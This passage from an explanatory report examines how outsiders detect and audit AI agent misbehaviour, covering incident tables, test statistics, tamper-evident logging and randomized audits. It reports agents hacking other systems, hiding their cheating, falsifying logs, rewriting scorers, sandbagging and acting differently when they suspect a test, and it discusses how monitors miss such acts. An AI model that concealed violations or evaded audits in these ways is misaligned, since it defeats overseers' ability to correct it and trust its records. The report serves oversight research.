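No outsider found this incident, and it is hard to see who could have. The police had a tip that looked like ordinary spam, and only Anthropic had the records that could identify its source. An evaluator with access to those records might have found it sooner, but METR's embedded team had not yet started. The case also shows that the damage an incident causes can understate its risk. This tip did no known harm, but a false tip that the police believed could have sent detectives to an innocent person's home, and for two months nobody at Anthropic would have known to warn the police.

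### Where reviewers and Anthropic differed

Outsiders have also checked Anthropic's written risk assessments, where the disagreements are about evidence rather than incidents. METR reviewed all or part of four of these documents in 2026. In March it read an unredacted version of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic sent a revised version during the review. METR (2026) reviewed both versions and expected the company to update the public report to match the revision.

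In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion, but probably would not have done so on the evidence Anthropic had presented. It agreed only because of what had emerged since, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. It also told Anthropic to survey more of its staff about their use of AI, frame the questions differently and offer more detailed answer options.

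This was useful to catch even though the rating didn't change, because a company that reaches the right answer from weak evidence may use the same evidence for its next model, when the answer could be wrong. By November, METR and Anthropic were further apart, and METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had by then seen a private version of Anthropic's report and much other internal data, so it is hard to explain the disagreement by saying METR lacked the facts.

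The remaining review, by Jurkovic and colleagues in October, covered the section on misalignment. Anthropic had raised its own estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, and no outsider had forced it to. Anthropic held a veto over the review and didn't use it, but the veto still weakens the evidence because readers can't know whether other reviews went unpublished under the same terms.

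METR reported in October that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and had found new vulnerabilities.

### Who found what

| Problem | Who found it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over a German website | Unclear; OpenAI knew before the press did | About three months until the public knew |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut them off; who noticed first is unclear | Four days from the first recorded hostile action |
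| Claude enters other organisations' systems through a faulty test environment | Anthropic, searching its records after OpenAI's disclosure | Not stated |
| Agents in AISI's test target real people | AISI's security team | Up to three days |
| Claude acts on real websites without authority | Anthropic | About two months for the police tip |
| Weaknesses in Anthropic's monitors | METR | Three weeks' work by one person |
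| Weaknesses in OpenAI's monitors | METR and Redwood Research | Three weeks' work by two people |
| Thin evidence for Anthropic's rating of research risk | METR | About three months after the February report |

The organisation running the agents discovered three of the five agent incidents. The evidence doesn't show who first noticed the other two, though Hugging Face, the victim of one, ended it. Evaluators invited by a company were not the first to discover any of the five. On this record, people who want developers to monitor their own agents are right that developers are best placed to detect an incident as it happens.

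The bottom three rows of the table suggest the opposite. METR and Redwood Research took only weeks to find weaknesses that the companies' much larger staffs had missed. Part of the reason may be that any new reviewers would have helped, in which case a second internal team could have done as well. But an internal team would have needed its employer's agreement to tell the public that the employer's evidence didn't support its conclusion.

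The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the evaluators. Until October none of them had a standing position inside a developer, so they couldn't have caught an incident as it happened. METR's assessment in the spring lasted a month, and its investigation at OpenAI began more than two weeks after the attack ended. The coming year should show whether the embedded teams will notice incidents first.

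Insiders weren't reliably quick to notice problems either. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on a large body of conversations with contractors, a gap Anthropic disclosed itself. This was a safeguard failure rather than an agent's act, but it lasted eleven months even though Anthropic had every record it needed to notice it.

This count includes only problems that someone noticed and made public, and the companies mostly decided what to publish. The German website shows that a developer may know about an incident and stay silent. The table is therefore better evidence of what each group can find than of how often agents misbehave.

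### Investigations without the company's consent

Senators from both parties sent OpenAI questions about the break-in, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). On 30 September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. The subcommittee's Republican chair, Josh Hawley, said that Sam Altman had declined an invitation to testify, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). The senators heard from outsiders, including METR's president, Chris Painter, who described how the agents had spent days trying to conceal their cheating and called the break-in "just an offshoot" of that effort.

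Painter told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems do (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). METR could supply such facts because OpenAI had given it access two months earlier. Without that access, the subcommittee would have had to rely on OpenAI's published account and on Hugging Face, which saw only its side of the attack.

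Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, repeated his company's call for independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that many incidents never become public. Liu also reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a campaign group, sued OpenAI the day before, asking a California court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". If the case goes ahead, the court could order OpenAI to produce records that METR had no right to demand, but that might take years.

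Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, propose a faster option, a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in specialists such as METR. They point out that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts, and that everyone known to have examined the break-in did so with OpenAI's consent. The new body would set its own scope, so it could have investigated events as far back as May.

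Compelling companies to cooperate with investigators has drawbacks. In the August investigation, OpenAI's researchers explained how they had assembled the data, ran searches on request and raised the limits on how much computing the investigators could use. Staff who expected a prosecution might answer through lawyers instead. A company that feared investigation might also keep fewer records, so a power to investigate would need to come with a duty to log. METR proposed a voluntary version of this arrangement in July.

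Such a body would also have to hear about an incident before it could investigate. New York's 72-hour reporting rule, due to start in January, covers serious safety incidents, and a false tip that went into a spam folder probably wouldn't qualify. The deadline would be of little use in a case like Philadelphia's anyway, because for most of the two months Anthropic didn't know there was anything to report.

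## How much behaviour a test can establish

An investigator needs an incident to work from, but a tester can look for trouble earlier by giving an agent a task many times and counting the runs that go wrong. Anyone who can run the agent can do this, even without access to the developer's offices or records. The count supports a definite conclusion, though usually a weaker one than people expect.

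### What a clean record supports

Suppose a tester runs the clinic's appointment agent 300 times and it never shows a record to the wrong patient. It might still do so occasionally, because 300 runs can easily miss a rare failure. Let p be the chance of failure on any one run, and assume p never changes and no run affects another. The probability that one run has no failure is 1 − p, so the probability that a test of n runs has no failures is (1 − p)^n.

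If an agent fails each run independently with probability p, its chance of completing n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with a clean record, testers conventionally set this chance to 5% and solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n clean runs, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing all n runs without a failure.

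| Clean runs | Failure rate they support | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | Under 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | Under 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Under 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Under 0.01% | 100 |

Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. At that rate, a vendor serving 200 clinics, each handling 100 requests a day, would have about two failures a day. That may be tolerable if the agent books the wrong time, but not if it leaks a record.

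Drug companies have the same problem when a feared side effect never appears in a trial, and regulators call for the same rule, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. Another medical paper, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, advises readers of a clean result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Thoroughness matters as much for agents, because if a monitor catches only a fraction d of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after n apparently clean runs rises from 3/n to 3/(nd). If it catches half, 300 such runs support only the claim that the failure rate is under 2%.

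Anthropic's search for break-ins by Claude shows how hard it is to be thorough. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth in a set that the scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The size of that search is reassuring, but a scan that catches only about half of all break-ins could still find all four known cases.

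### Ten runs in 122

When failures appear, a tester can estimate how common they are. The 10 bad runs out of 122 in AISI's July hacking test give a rate of 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%. At that rate, a tester who did only 20 runs would see no bad runs about 18% of the time (0.918^20 ≈ 0.18).

The overall figure hides a large difference between models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval | Chance that 20 runs would miss it |
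|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11–35% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–15% | 56% |
| The five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% | – |

Twenty runs would almost certainly have revealed misconduct by Mythos 5, but more often than not would have revealed none by GPT-5.6 Sol. The five models with no recorded misconduct averaged fewer than nine runs each, so the test provides very little evidence about any one of them.

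Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and used. Some of the ten runs may therefore have gone wrong only because an earlier one had. AISI also cautions that it saw few events, under very specific conditions, and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

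### Gray Swan's public tracker

Outsiders can also compare many models without special access. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched a public tracker on 1 December 2026 with results from 17 sets of tests. One set measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this set has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the scorer or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, and didn't report it.

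Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, a gap that can't plausibly be chance. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, and publishes results for every model it tests. A buyer comparing two models therefore has evidence that neither developer hand-picked.

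The finer rankings are much less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon at 8.0% could be partly luck. The number of different scenarios matters more than the number of times each variant is repeated, because an agent that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again. An agent that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios could still cheat in up to about 11% of scenarios of that kind.

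A good score on cheating is also weak evidence about other faults. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports Gray Swan's results on prompt injection, in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Attackers had a 2.3% chance of breaking it at least once in 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models cheated less than any of Google's. The clinic would need to consider both results, since its agent reads messages from strangers and works without supervision.

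Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and keeps editorial control, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest, and it publishes the data, so others can look for signs of favouritism. The tracker covers released models, so it can't show how agents behave at a developer before release, or with the tools and permissions a particular vendor has given them.

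### Test tasks and real work

To apply any of these rates to real use, a tester has to assume that the test tasks resemble the agent's actual work, but the two often differ in length. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before it used Claude Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in later, monitored use. Anthropic was most worried about long tasks on networked systems, which testers can hardly reproduce in a day.

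Small changes in wording can matter even more. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, gave an earlier version of OpenAI's Astra a chess game meant to measure "your ability". In all 20 runs, the model secretly used Stockfish, a powerful chess program available on the same computer. After Hoang added a file defining the model's ability as what it could work out for itself, the model used Stockfish in none of five runs.

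With only five runs, the true rate could still be as high as 45%, but the change is far too large to be chance. Hoang thinks the original wording may have been unfair to the model, since "your ability" could include the tools at hand. But people who instruct agents at work seldom define their terms as carefully as Hoang did, so the first figure may be the better guide to ordinary use. Similarly, AISI hadn't told its agents to stay off the open internet or avoid manipulating real people, because it hadn't been clear before that such instructions were necessary.

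Tests can also exaggerate the danger. Anthropic (2026) deliberately searched for serious misbehaviour by running models from six developers in simulations. Such a study can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but the rates it finds will be higher than in everyday work. Misbehaviour does happen outside simulations, though. Anthropic cites an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code.

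Attackers pose a different problem because they choose the inputs most likely to make an agent fail. In a public competition in spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to break agents built on 22 models, about 62,000 of which succeeded, according to Gray Swan (2025) and The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Every agent failed at least once, and one attack obtained another patient's medical record. The average success rate was only 3.4%, but at that rate on each attempt, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding within 20 attempts.

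*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) argues that fixed tests give a false sense of security because their predefined attacks don't adapt to the agent. Zou works for Gray Swan, which sells adaptive testing, but the arithmetic supports the argument. An attacker who finds a method that works will keep using it, so the clinic can't treat a 3% failure rate under attack like a 3% rate of booking errors.

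Finally, a test may not measure what its designers intended. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of AISI's tests of what models can do. A model that finds a shortcut may appear to have a skill it lacks. NIST, the American standards agency, reviewed records of earlier tests for such cheating and had people confirm each case it reported. It warns that its counts include only what its current tool detected, which may not be every case.

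### Changes after the test

A result also applies only to the agent the tester ran. In April 2026 AISI examined GPT-5.5 before its release but could not run proper tests to verify "the effectiveness of the final configuration", according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The last changes may well have worked, but AISI's earlier tests couldn't show that, so the public had only OpenAI's word for it.

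For vendors, the biggest change is usually a new model. In November reports dated six days apart, Gray Swan measured cheating rates of 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. A vendor that switched from Neon to Hydrogen would more than double its agent's rate without changing anything else. An update can also lower the rate. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, compared with 4.1% for Opus 5.5, so an old result can make a developer's current agent look worse than it is, as well as better.

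### When the agent suspects a test

*Claude Mythos* (Rathod, 2026) cites a figure of 29% for evaluation awareness from Anthropic's own report on Claude Mythos Preview. How much this awareness matters depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose an agent recognises a random 29% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Of 300 clean runs, 213 would still be informative, and the upper limit on the failure rate would rise only from 1% to 1.4%. But if the agent recognises every test of serious misconduct, perhaps because those scenarios look the most contrived, even 30,000 clean runs would establish nothing about such misconduct in real use.

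A model's understanding of a test can greatly affect its score. SEIKOURI's *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent* describes an OpenAI experiment in which changing the objective stated to GPT-6.1 Sol moved its score by 74 points. That is more than the gap between the best and worst models on Gray Swan's cheating test, although the two tests measure different things.

The same uncertainty affects AISI's replays of its July test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer Claude models attacked less often because they were better trained or because they were aware of the test. More runs of the same test can't settle this, because both explanations predict fewer attacks. Their predictions differ when the agent has no reason to suspect a test.

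A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't excuse bad behaviour. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons. Models from other developers produced similar results. An agent that can convince itself that a real person is fictional is dangerous outside tests too. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence of a fault even when the model says it is in a simulation.

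### Sampling real use, retesting and expiry dates

Testers can avoid much of this by examining work the agent has already done. If an outsider picked 3,000 of the clinic's completed requests at random and found no failures, the failure rate for that period would be below about 0.1%. The tasks would be real, and the agent would have had no test to recognise. But the outsider would have to see patients' records, and any failure in the sample would already have affected somebody. A sample from a month without attacks would also not show how the agent handles them.

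A vendor can limit the harm by releasing an update to a few customers first. The Institute for Security and Technology recommends this kind of staged release, together with live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether to continue. If the vendor with 200 clinics started with two, it would have 200 requests a day to examine and would reach 3,000 in 15 days. That is a long time for a company that gets a new model every few weeks, but a serious and common fault would probably show up in the first day or two.

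Retesting after a change catches large differences more easily than small ones. If an update doubled an agent's failure rate from 1% to 2%, a tester would need about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The comparison also requires access to the old version, which outside testers may no longer have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, call for stable access to the same model so that others can repeat a test. They also note that limits on how fast outsiders may query a released model can prevent statistically significant results.

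Testers often have little time as well. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. If each run of a long task took two hours, completing 30,000 runs in a full week would require running about 360 agents continuously. For rare failures, testers will usually have to rely on records of real use or on deliberate attempts to provoke the agent.

Whatever evidence testers use, they can attach expiry conditions like those Brundage and colleagues propose. Under that proposal, alongside automated monitoring, auditors would periodically examine a company's governance and safety culture in depth and review major changes, such as a new release or a serious incident, as they happen. A report on the clinic's agent might list the number of runs, the model version, the tools and the permissions, and lapse after three months or as soon as the model, tools or permissions changed.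 The clinic would know if it had granted the agent new permissions, but it might not know that the vendor had switched models unless the vendor told it or the agent's log recorded the version.

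## Whether the records of an agent's actions can be trusted

If the vendor keeps that log, the clinic has to trust the vendor about the model version too. Most outside examiners likewise judge an agent from records that the examined company stores and hands over. Agents can also falsify records, as some did during the Hugging Face attack. An examiner therefore needs to know who could have changed a record and what it leaves out.

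### One payment, four grades of evidence

Suppose the clinic also has an agent that pays suppliers. It receives an invoice for $4,800, compares it with the order and the delivery note, and calls a payment tool with the amount and an account number. Months later, an auditor wants to know whether the money went to the right account. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade the evidence from 0 to 3 by who could have falsified it without anyone noticing.

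At grade 0, the auditor has only the agent's own account, such as a monthly summary stating that it paid every invoice correctly. If a hidden instruction in the supplier's note tricked the agent into paying a thief, the summary will probably list that payment as correct.

Grade 1 is the provider's log. Software outside the agent's control records each tool call with its time, amount and account number. If the vendor has set up permissions correctly, the agent can't edit the entry afterwards. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, advises companies to check whether an agent can alter the only record of what it did. Even with the right permissions, an administrator at the vendor could change the account number.

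Grade 2 uses hashes to make such changes visible. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and changing a single digit of the data produces a completely different hash. In a hash chain, the program computes each entry's hash from the entry and the previous hash, so h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁), h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂), and so on. If somebody alters the payment, its hash and every later hash will no longer match the recorded ones.

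Sirkkavaara's *Article 14 at runtime* recommends hash chains as a simple way to reveal tampering "without a trusted third party". This works only against someone who can't rewrite the whole chain. The vendor's administrator could change a payment record and recompute every later hash in seconds, leaving a log that looks intact. To make such a change detectable, an outside witness has to receive the latest hash regularly and keep it, since a recomputed chain wouldn't match it. If the witness receives a hash every midnight, the vendor can still rewrite the current day's entries. The vendor can also record a false payment in the first place, and the chain won't reveal it.

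Grade 3 uses attestation to stop the vendor from forging the agent's payment records. The agent's software runs in an enclave, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's administrator can't read or change. The hardware signs a statement containing a hash of the code and settings it loaded, and the auditor compares this hash with a published value. Only that code can use the key that signs the payment records, so the vendor can't sign a fake one. Somebody who compromised the hardware still could, and researchers have found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. Attestation also proves only which code ran, so if a forged invoice deceives the agent, the auditor will see a genuine record of a payment to the wrong person.

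| Evidence | Who could still falsify it unnoticed | Cost and maturity |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | The agent and anyone who controls it | Almost free, and common |
| The provider's log | The provider, or an operator with access to the server | Mainly storage; ordinary practice |
| A hash chain with an outside witness | The provider, before an entry joins the chain | Little extra computing, but somebody has to act as witness; web security has used a similar design for over a decade |
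| An attested record | Anyone who can compromise the hardware | Special hardware, and software adapted to it; researchers have shown it for single test runs |

Ghanem and Al-Bander give no prices, but they note that the auditor's work grows in proportion to the number of records to verify. They would apply the stronger protection only to records that the audit's conclusion depends on, partly because permanent records may contain personal data. The clinic could protect its payment records this way without doing the same for every calendar search.

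One proposal for attesting a working agent's tool calls is a specification, not a finished product. Verifiable inference, which would use mathematics instead of trusted hardware to prove that a particular model produced an output, is reportedly not ready for the largest models. Protected computation can be quick for a single test. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a confidential biosecurity benchmark in which the secure computation took just over a minute. Attesting everything an agent does for a year would be a much larger job.

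Vendors have little outside pressure to go beyond grade 1. Neither the EU AI Act nor AIUC-1 requires logs to reveal tampering.

For a payment, the auditor can get independent evidence more easily, from the bank's own record. The vendor can't edit that record, and comparing it with the log would reveal a wrong account number. Hugging Face's records served a similar purpose in July, showing what had happened on its servers independently of anything OpenAI had stored. But many actions leave no second record. If an agent reads a patient's file without permission and sends nothing out, the only evidence may be in the vendor's log.

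### Intact records with gaps

A record can be unaltered and still omit what the auditor needs. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a verification company, who examined the company's own register of hashes for 3,413 web addresses. Certisyn had to exclude 82 addresses because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of them, reading stopped exactly at the instrument's limit of 8,388,608 bytes. The company could sign the hash of a truncated page, have it witnessed and attest it, and the hash would be correct, but it would cover only the part before the cut. A payment log that kept only the first few hundred characters of each tool call could lose the account number in the same way.

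The gap is harder to notice when several agents share a job. One agent might match the invoice, a second look up the supplier's account and a third make the payment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for businesses whose agents work across organisations, points out that no single log contains the full chain of reasoning. Even if all three logs are intact, the auditor might struggle to work out why the account number changed between the second agent and the third.

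To deal with this, Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to state three things:

- whether the observation finished
- which population of events it came from
- what the company left out, and why

If a record doesn't state its scope, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the actions recorded in it. This rule is separate from the four grades because stronger protection against tampering doesn't fill gaps in a record. A vendor could state the scope falsely, but a specific claim, such as having recorded all 1,240 payments in October, gives the auditor a figure to compare with the bank's total, which a log with no description doesn't.

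An agent's settings need to be recorded as carefully as its actions. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a package of safeguards that shipped with most of its rules not loaded and no warning of the problem. A record of the package's name and version would have been accurate but would have misled an auditor about how well the safeguards protected the agent.

### AI auditors and shared blind spots

Even complete records are of little use if nobody can read them all. Auditors increasingly use AI models to read them, as METR's investigators did at OpenAI, so they also need to know how much the models miss.

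In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) tested five models as auditors on transcripts of agents at work, which human reviewers had already labelled for misbehaviour. When the auditors were set to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless transcripts, the best of them caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. In one case, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that scored its work so that every answer would pass, and described the trick in its reasoning. All the AI auditors recognised this as cheating. But auditors can't count on agents to describe their cheating so openly. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found from AISI's tests of models before release that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent, including through its reasoning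 text, are weakening.

Hall and Thompson conclude that these auditors aren't good enough where somebody must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The first conclusion follows from the false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 transcripts were bad, an auditor that caught 80% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would flag 80 bad transcripts and 495 harmless ones. People would have to read all 575 to find the 80, and would never see the other 20 bad ones.

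The second conclusion is less secure when misbehaviour is rare. An analyst could estimate how often it occurs by subtracting the expected false alarms from the total number of alarms. But in this example, where the true rate is 1%, an error of half a percentage point in the assumed false-alarm rate could make the estimate as low as 0.3% or as high as 1.7%. The method is much more reliable when misbehaviour is common.

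Adding more AI auditors doesn't help much if they make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent and its auditor each miss a proportion p of faults, and let r be the correlation between their misses, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The chance that both miss a fault is p² + r × p(1 − p). If each misses 10% of faults, 1% get past both when their misses are independent, and 5.5% when r = 0.5.

The same correlation limits how much a large panel can add. For n auditors, the variance of their average result is (1 + (n − 1)r) times what it would be if they were independent. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent auditors who would be equally informative:

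effective opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation r between auditors is 0.5, ten of them are worth about 1.8 independent opinions and a hundred are worth 1.98. The number approaches 1/r as auditors are added, so here it never exceeds two. A study that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite gives some support for a correlation of this size. In it, nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. Those judges were grading text, though, and auditors of agents might be more or less correlated.

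A blind spot that every copy of a model shares sets a firmer limit on what extra auditors can catch. If 20% of faults fall in the blind spot and each auditor independently misses 10% of the rest, the chance that all n auditors miss a fault is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1ⁿ. One auditor misses 28% of faults, two together miss 20.8% and three miss 20.1%, and adding more copies never brings the figure below 20%. Pairing one copy with an equally accurate auditor whose mistakes were independent of the copy's would bring it down to about 8%.

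The size of any real blind spot is unknown. Taiko Toeda, who replicated Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations, pointed out that two auditors may agree because some faults are hard for everybody. Enough further attempts would catch most of those faults. This explanation and a real blind spot can both fit the same results from pairs of auditors. In one comparison based on the nine judges, nine auditors would miss either 4.6% or 0.9% of faults, depending on the explanation. Testing panels of three or more would begin to separate the two. Hall and Thompson haven't yet reported whether models go easier on others from the same company.

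Changing vendors therefore isn't a complete solution. Long before language models, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written independently to the same specification, and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance.

Some checks don't need a model. A short program can compare each invoice with its order and delivery note, and it will catch a duplicate invoice with an altered account number no matter how persuasive the supplier's message is. But it finds only what it was written to find, and if it reads the same truncated log as the agent, it will miss the same entries. A person who repeats an important check also avoids the model's blind spots, although some faults are hard for people to spot too.

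Traditional auditors have been slow to measure this kind of problem in their own work. Britain's Financial Reporting Council found that none of the country's six largest audit firms formally monitored how their automated tools affected audit quality.

### Judging an audit by its lowest grade

Ghanem and Al-Bander combine these concerns with the one about who controls and pays the auditor. They give each audit three grades from 0 to 3:

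1. Control runs from self-review to an auditor whom somebody else appoints and pays.
2. Shared technology runs from 0, for an auditor using the agent's own model, tools and hosting, to 3, for one that shares no AI component and gets its data by an independent route. A company that won't disclose what its agent runs on can't score above 1.
3. Evidence is the scale from the agent's own account to the attested record.

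The audit as a whole gets the lowest of its three grades, on the reasoning that somebody who wants an undeserved good report needs only one weakness. If a regulator appointed the auditor, but the auditor used the agent's own model to read the agent's own summary, the audit's grade would be 0.

They worked through the example of an invoice agent like the clinic's to see what the grades might mean in practice. Provided the records contain evidence of the fault, their model multiplies the chance that the auditor catches a fault the agent missed by the chance that somebody reports it. The table gives results for two of their four kinds of fault. In one, a hidden instruction stops the agent from flagging a bad invoice, and in the other, an operator rewrites the log afterwards.

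| Audit | Control, technology, evidence | Lowest grade | Hidden instruction | Rewritten log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model, provider's log | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model, witnessed log | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 90% |
| Internal team, different technology, attested records | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 60% |
| Regulator's auditor, different technology, provider's log | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 85.9% | 0% |
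| Outside firm, different technology, attested records | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 90% |

Ghanem and Al-Bander's most striking figure, the 5.9% in the first row, is calculated from assumptions, not measured. They assume that 90% of a same-model auditor's misses come from causes it shares with the agent, which leaves it about a 9.9% chance of catching what the agent missed, and that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches. Multiplying the two gives 5.9%. Other plausible assumptions give results between 2.0% and 15.7%. The model also leaves out faults that the human team would find on its own, and Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting the numbers as expected detection rates for a real system.

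The zeros are more reliable because they depend on the type of record rather than on a guessed percentage. If an operator can rewrite the provider's log without leaving a trace, no auditor who relies only on that log will notice the change, whoever appointed the auditor. Outside evidence, such as a bank statement showing a payment, could still expose it.

The rule of taking the lowest grade also has faults. The three scales measure different things, so a 1 for control isn't necessarily as bad as a 1 for evidence. In the model, an internal team with attested records and different technology gets grade 1 but outperforms some audits with grade 2. Ghanem and Al-Bander concede this and want auditors to publish all three grades. Their model also doesn't penalise false alarms, so an auditor that flagged everything would score well.

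METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack would probably get a 0 under this rule, because the model that did most of the reading had also taken part in the attack. The investigation still corrected the public account of how many agents were involved. A low grade is a reason to doubt that an audit found everything, but a much weaker reason to doubt the problems it did find, especially if a person has confirmed them.

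### Random audits when an agent can hide evidence

The discussion so far has assumed that an agent's behaviour is fixed, but an agent may behave differently if it expects an audit. In July, many of OpenAI's agents already had the answers they needed but kept attacking other systems to defeat a check on how they had obtained them, even though OpenAI's grader made no such check.

The economists Gans and Holden (2026) open their working paper, *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, with this case. They model a company that sets an agent's objective and audits some of its runs at random. The agent chooses between an authorised and an unauthorised action, and if it takes the unauthorised one, it also chooses how much effort to put into hiding the evidence.

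In the model, more auditing deters some agents from breaking the rules, but those that still break them hide it better. The share of violations that auditors catch can therefore fall as auditing increases. Suppose auditors catch 50 of 100 violations, and stronger auditing then cuts violations to 40, of which they catch 12. The catch rate has dropped from 50% to 30% even though the agents are behaving better, so a company can't judge its audits by the catch rate alone.

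A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows why surviving evidence matters. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit from a violation and loses 10 if caught, and auditing the run detects the violation 80% of the time. If the company audits a share a of runs, the expected penalty is a × 0.8 × 10. This equals the gain when a is 12.5%, so the company has to audit at least that share to deter the violation. If the agent can destroy half the evidence, detection falls to 40% and the company has to audit at least 25% of runs. If detection falls to 8%, even auditing every run isn't enough.

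The company could instead raise the penalty to 100, and auditing 12.5% of runs would be enough again despite 8% detection. Gans and Holden find that rare audits can deter every type of agent in their model if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent can't find out beforehand which runs the company will audit, and the company can make the penalty large enough. If an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, no penalty and no amount of auditing will deter every type. The company then has to protect the records better, make hiding harder or reduce what the agent gains from the violation.

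An agent has most reason to find out which runs a company will audit when audits are rare and penalties are heavy. If it finds out, it can behave well in those runs and cheat in the rest. Gans and Holden show that this sets a minimum audit rate that larger penalties cannot lower. A company can reduce the danger by choosing which runs to audit only after the agent has finished.

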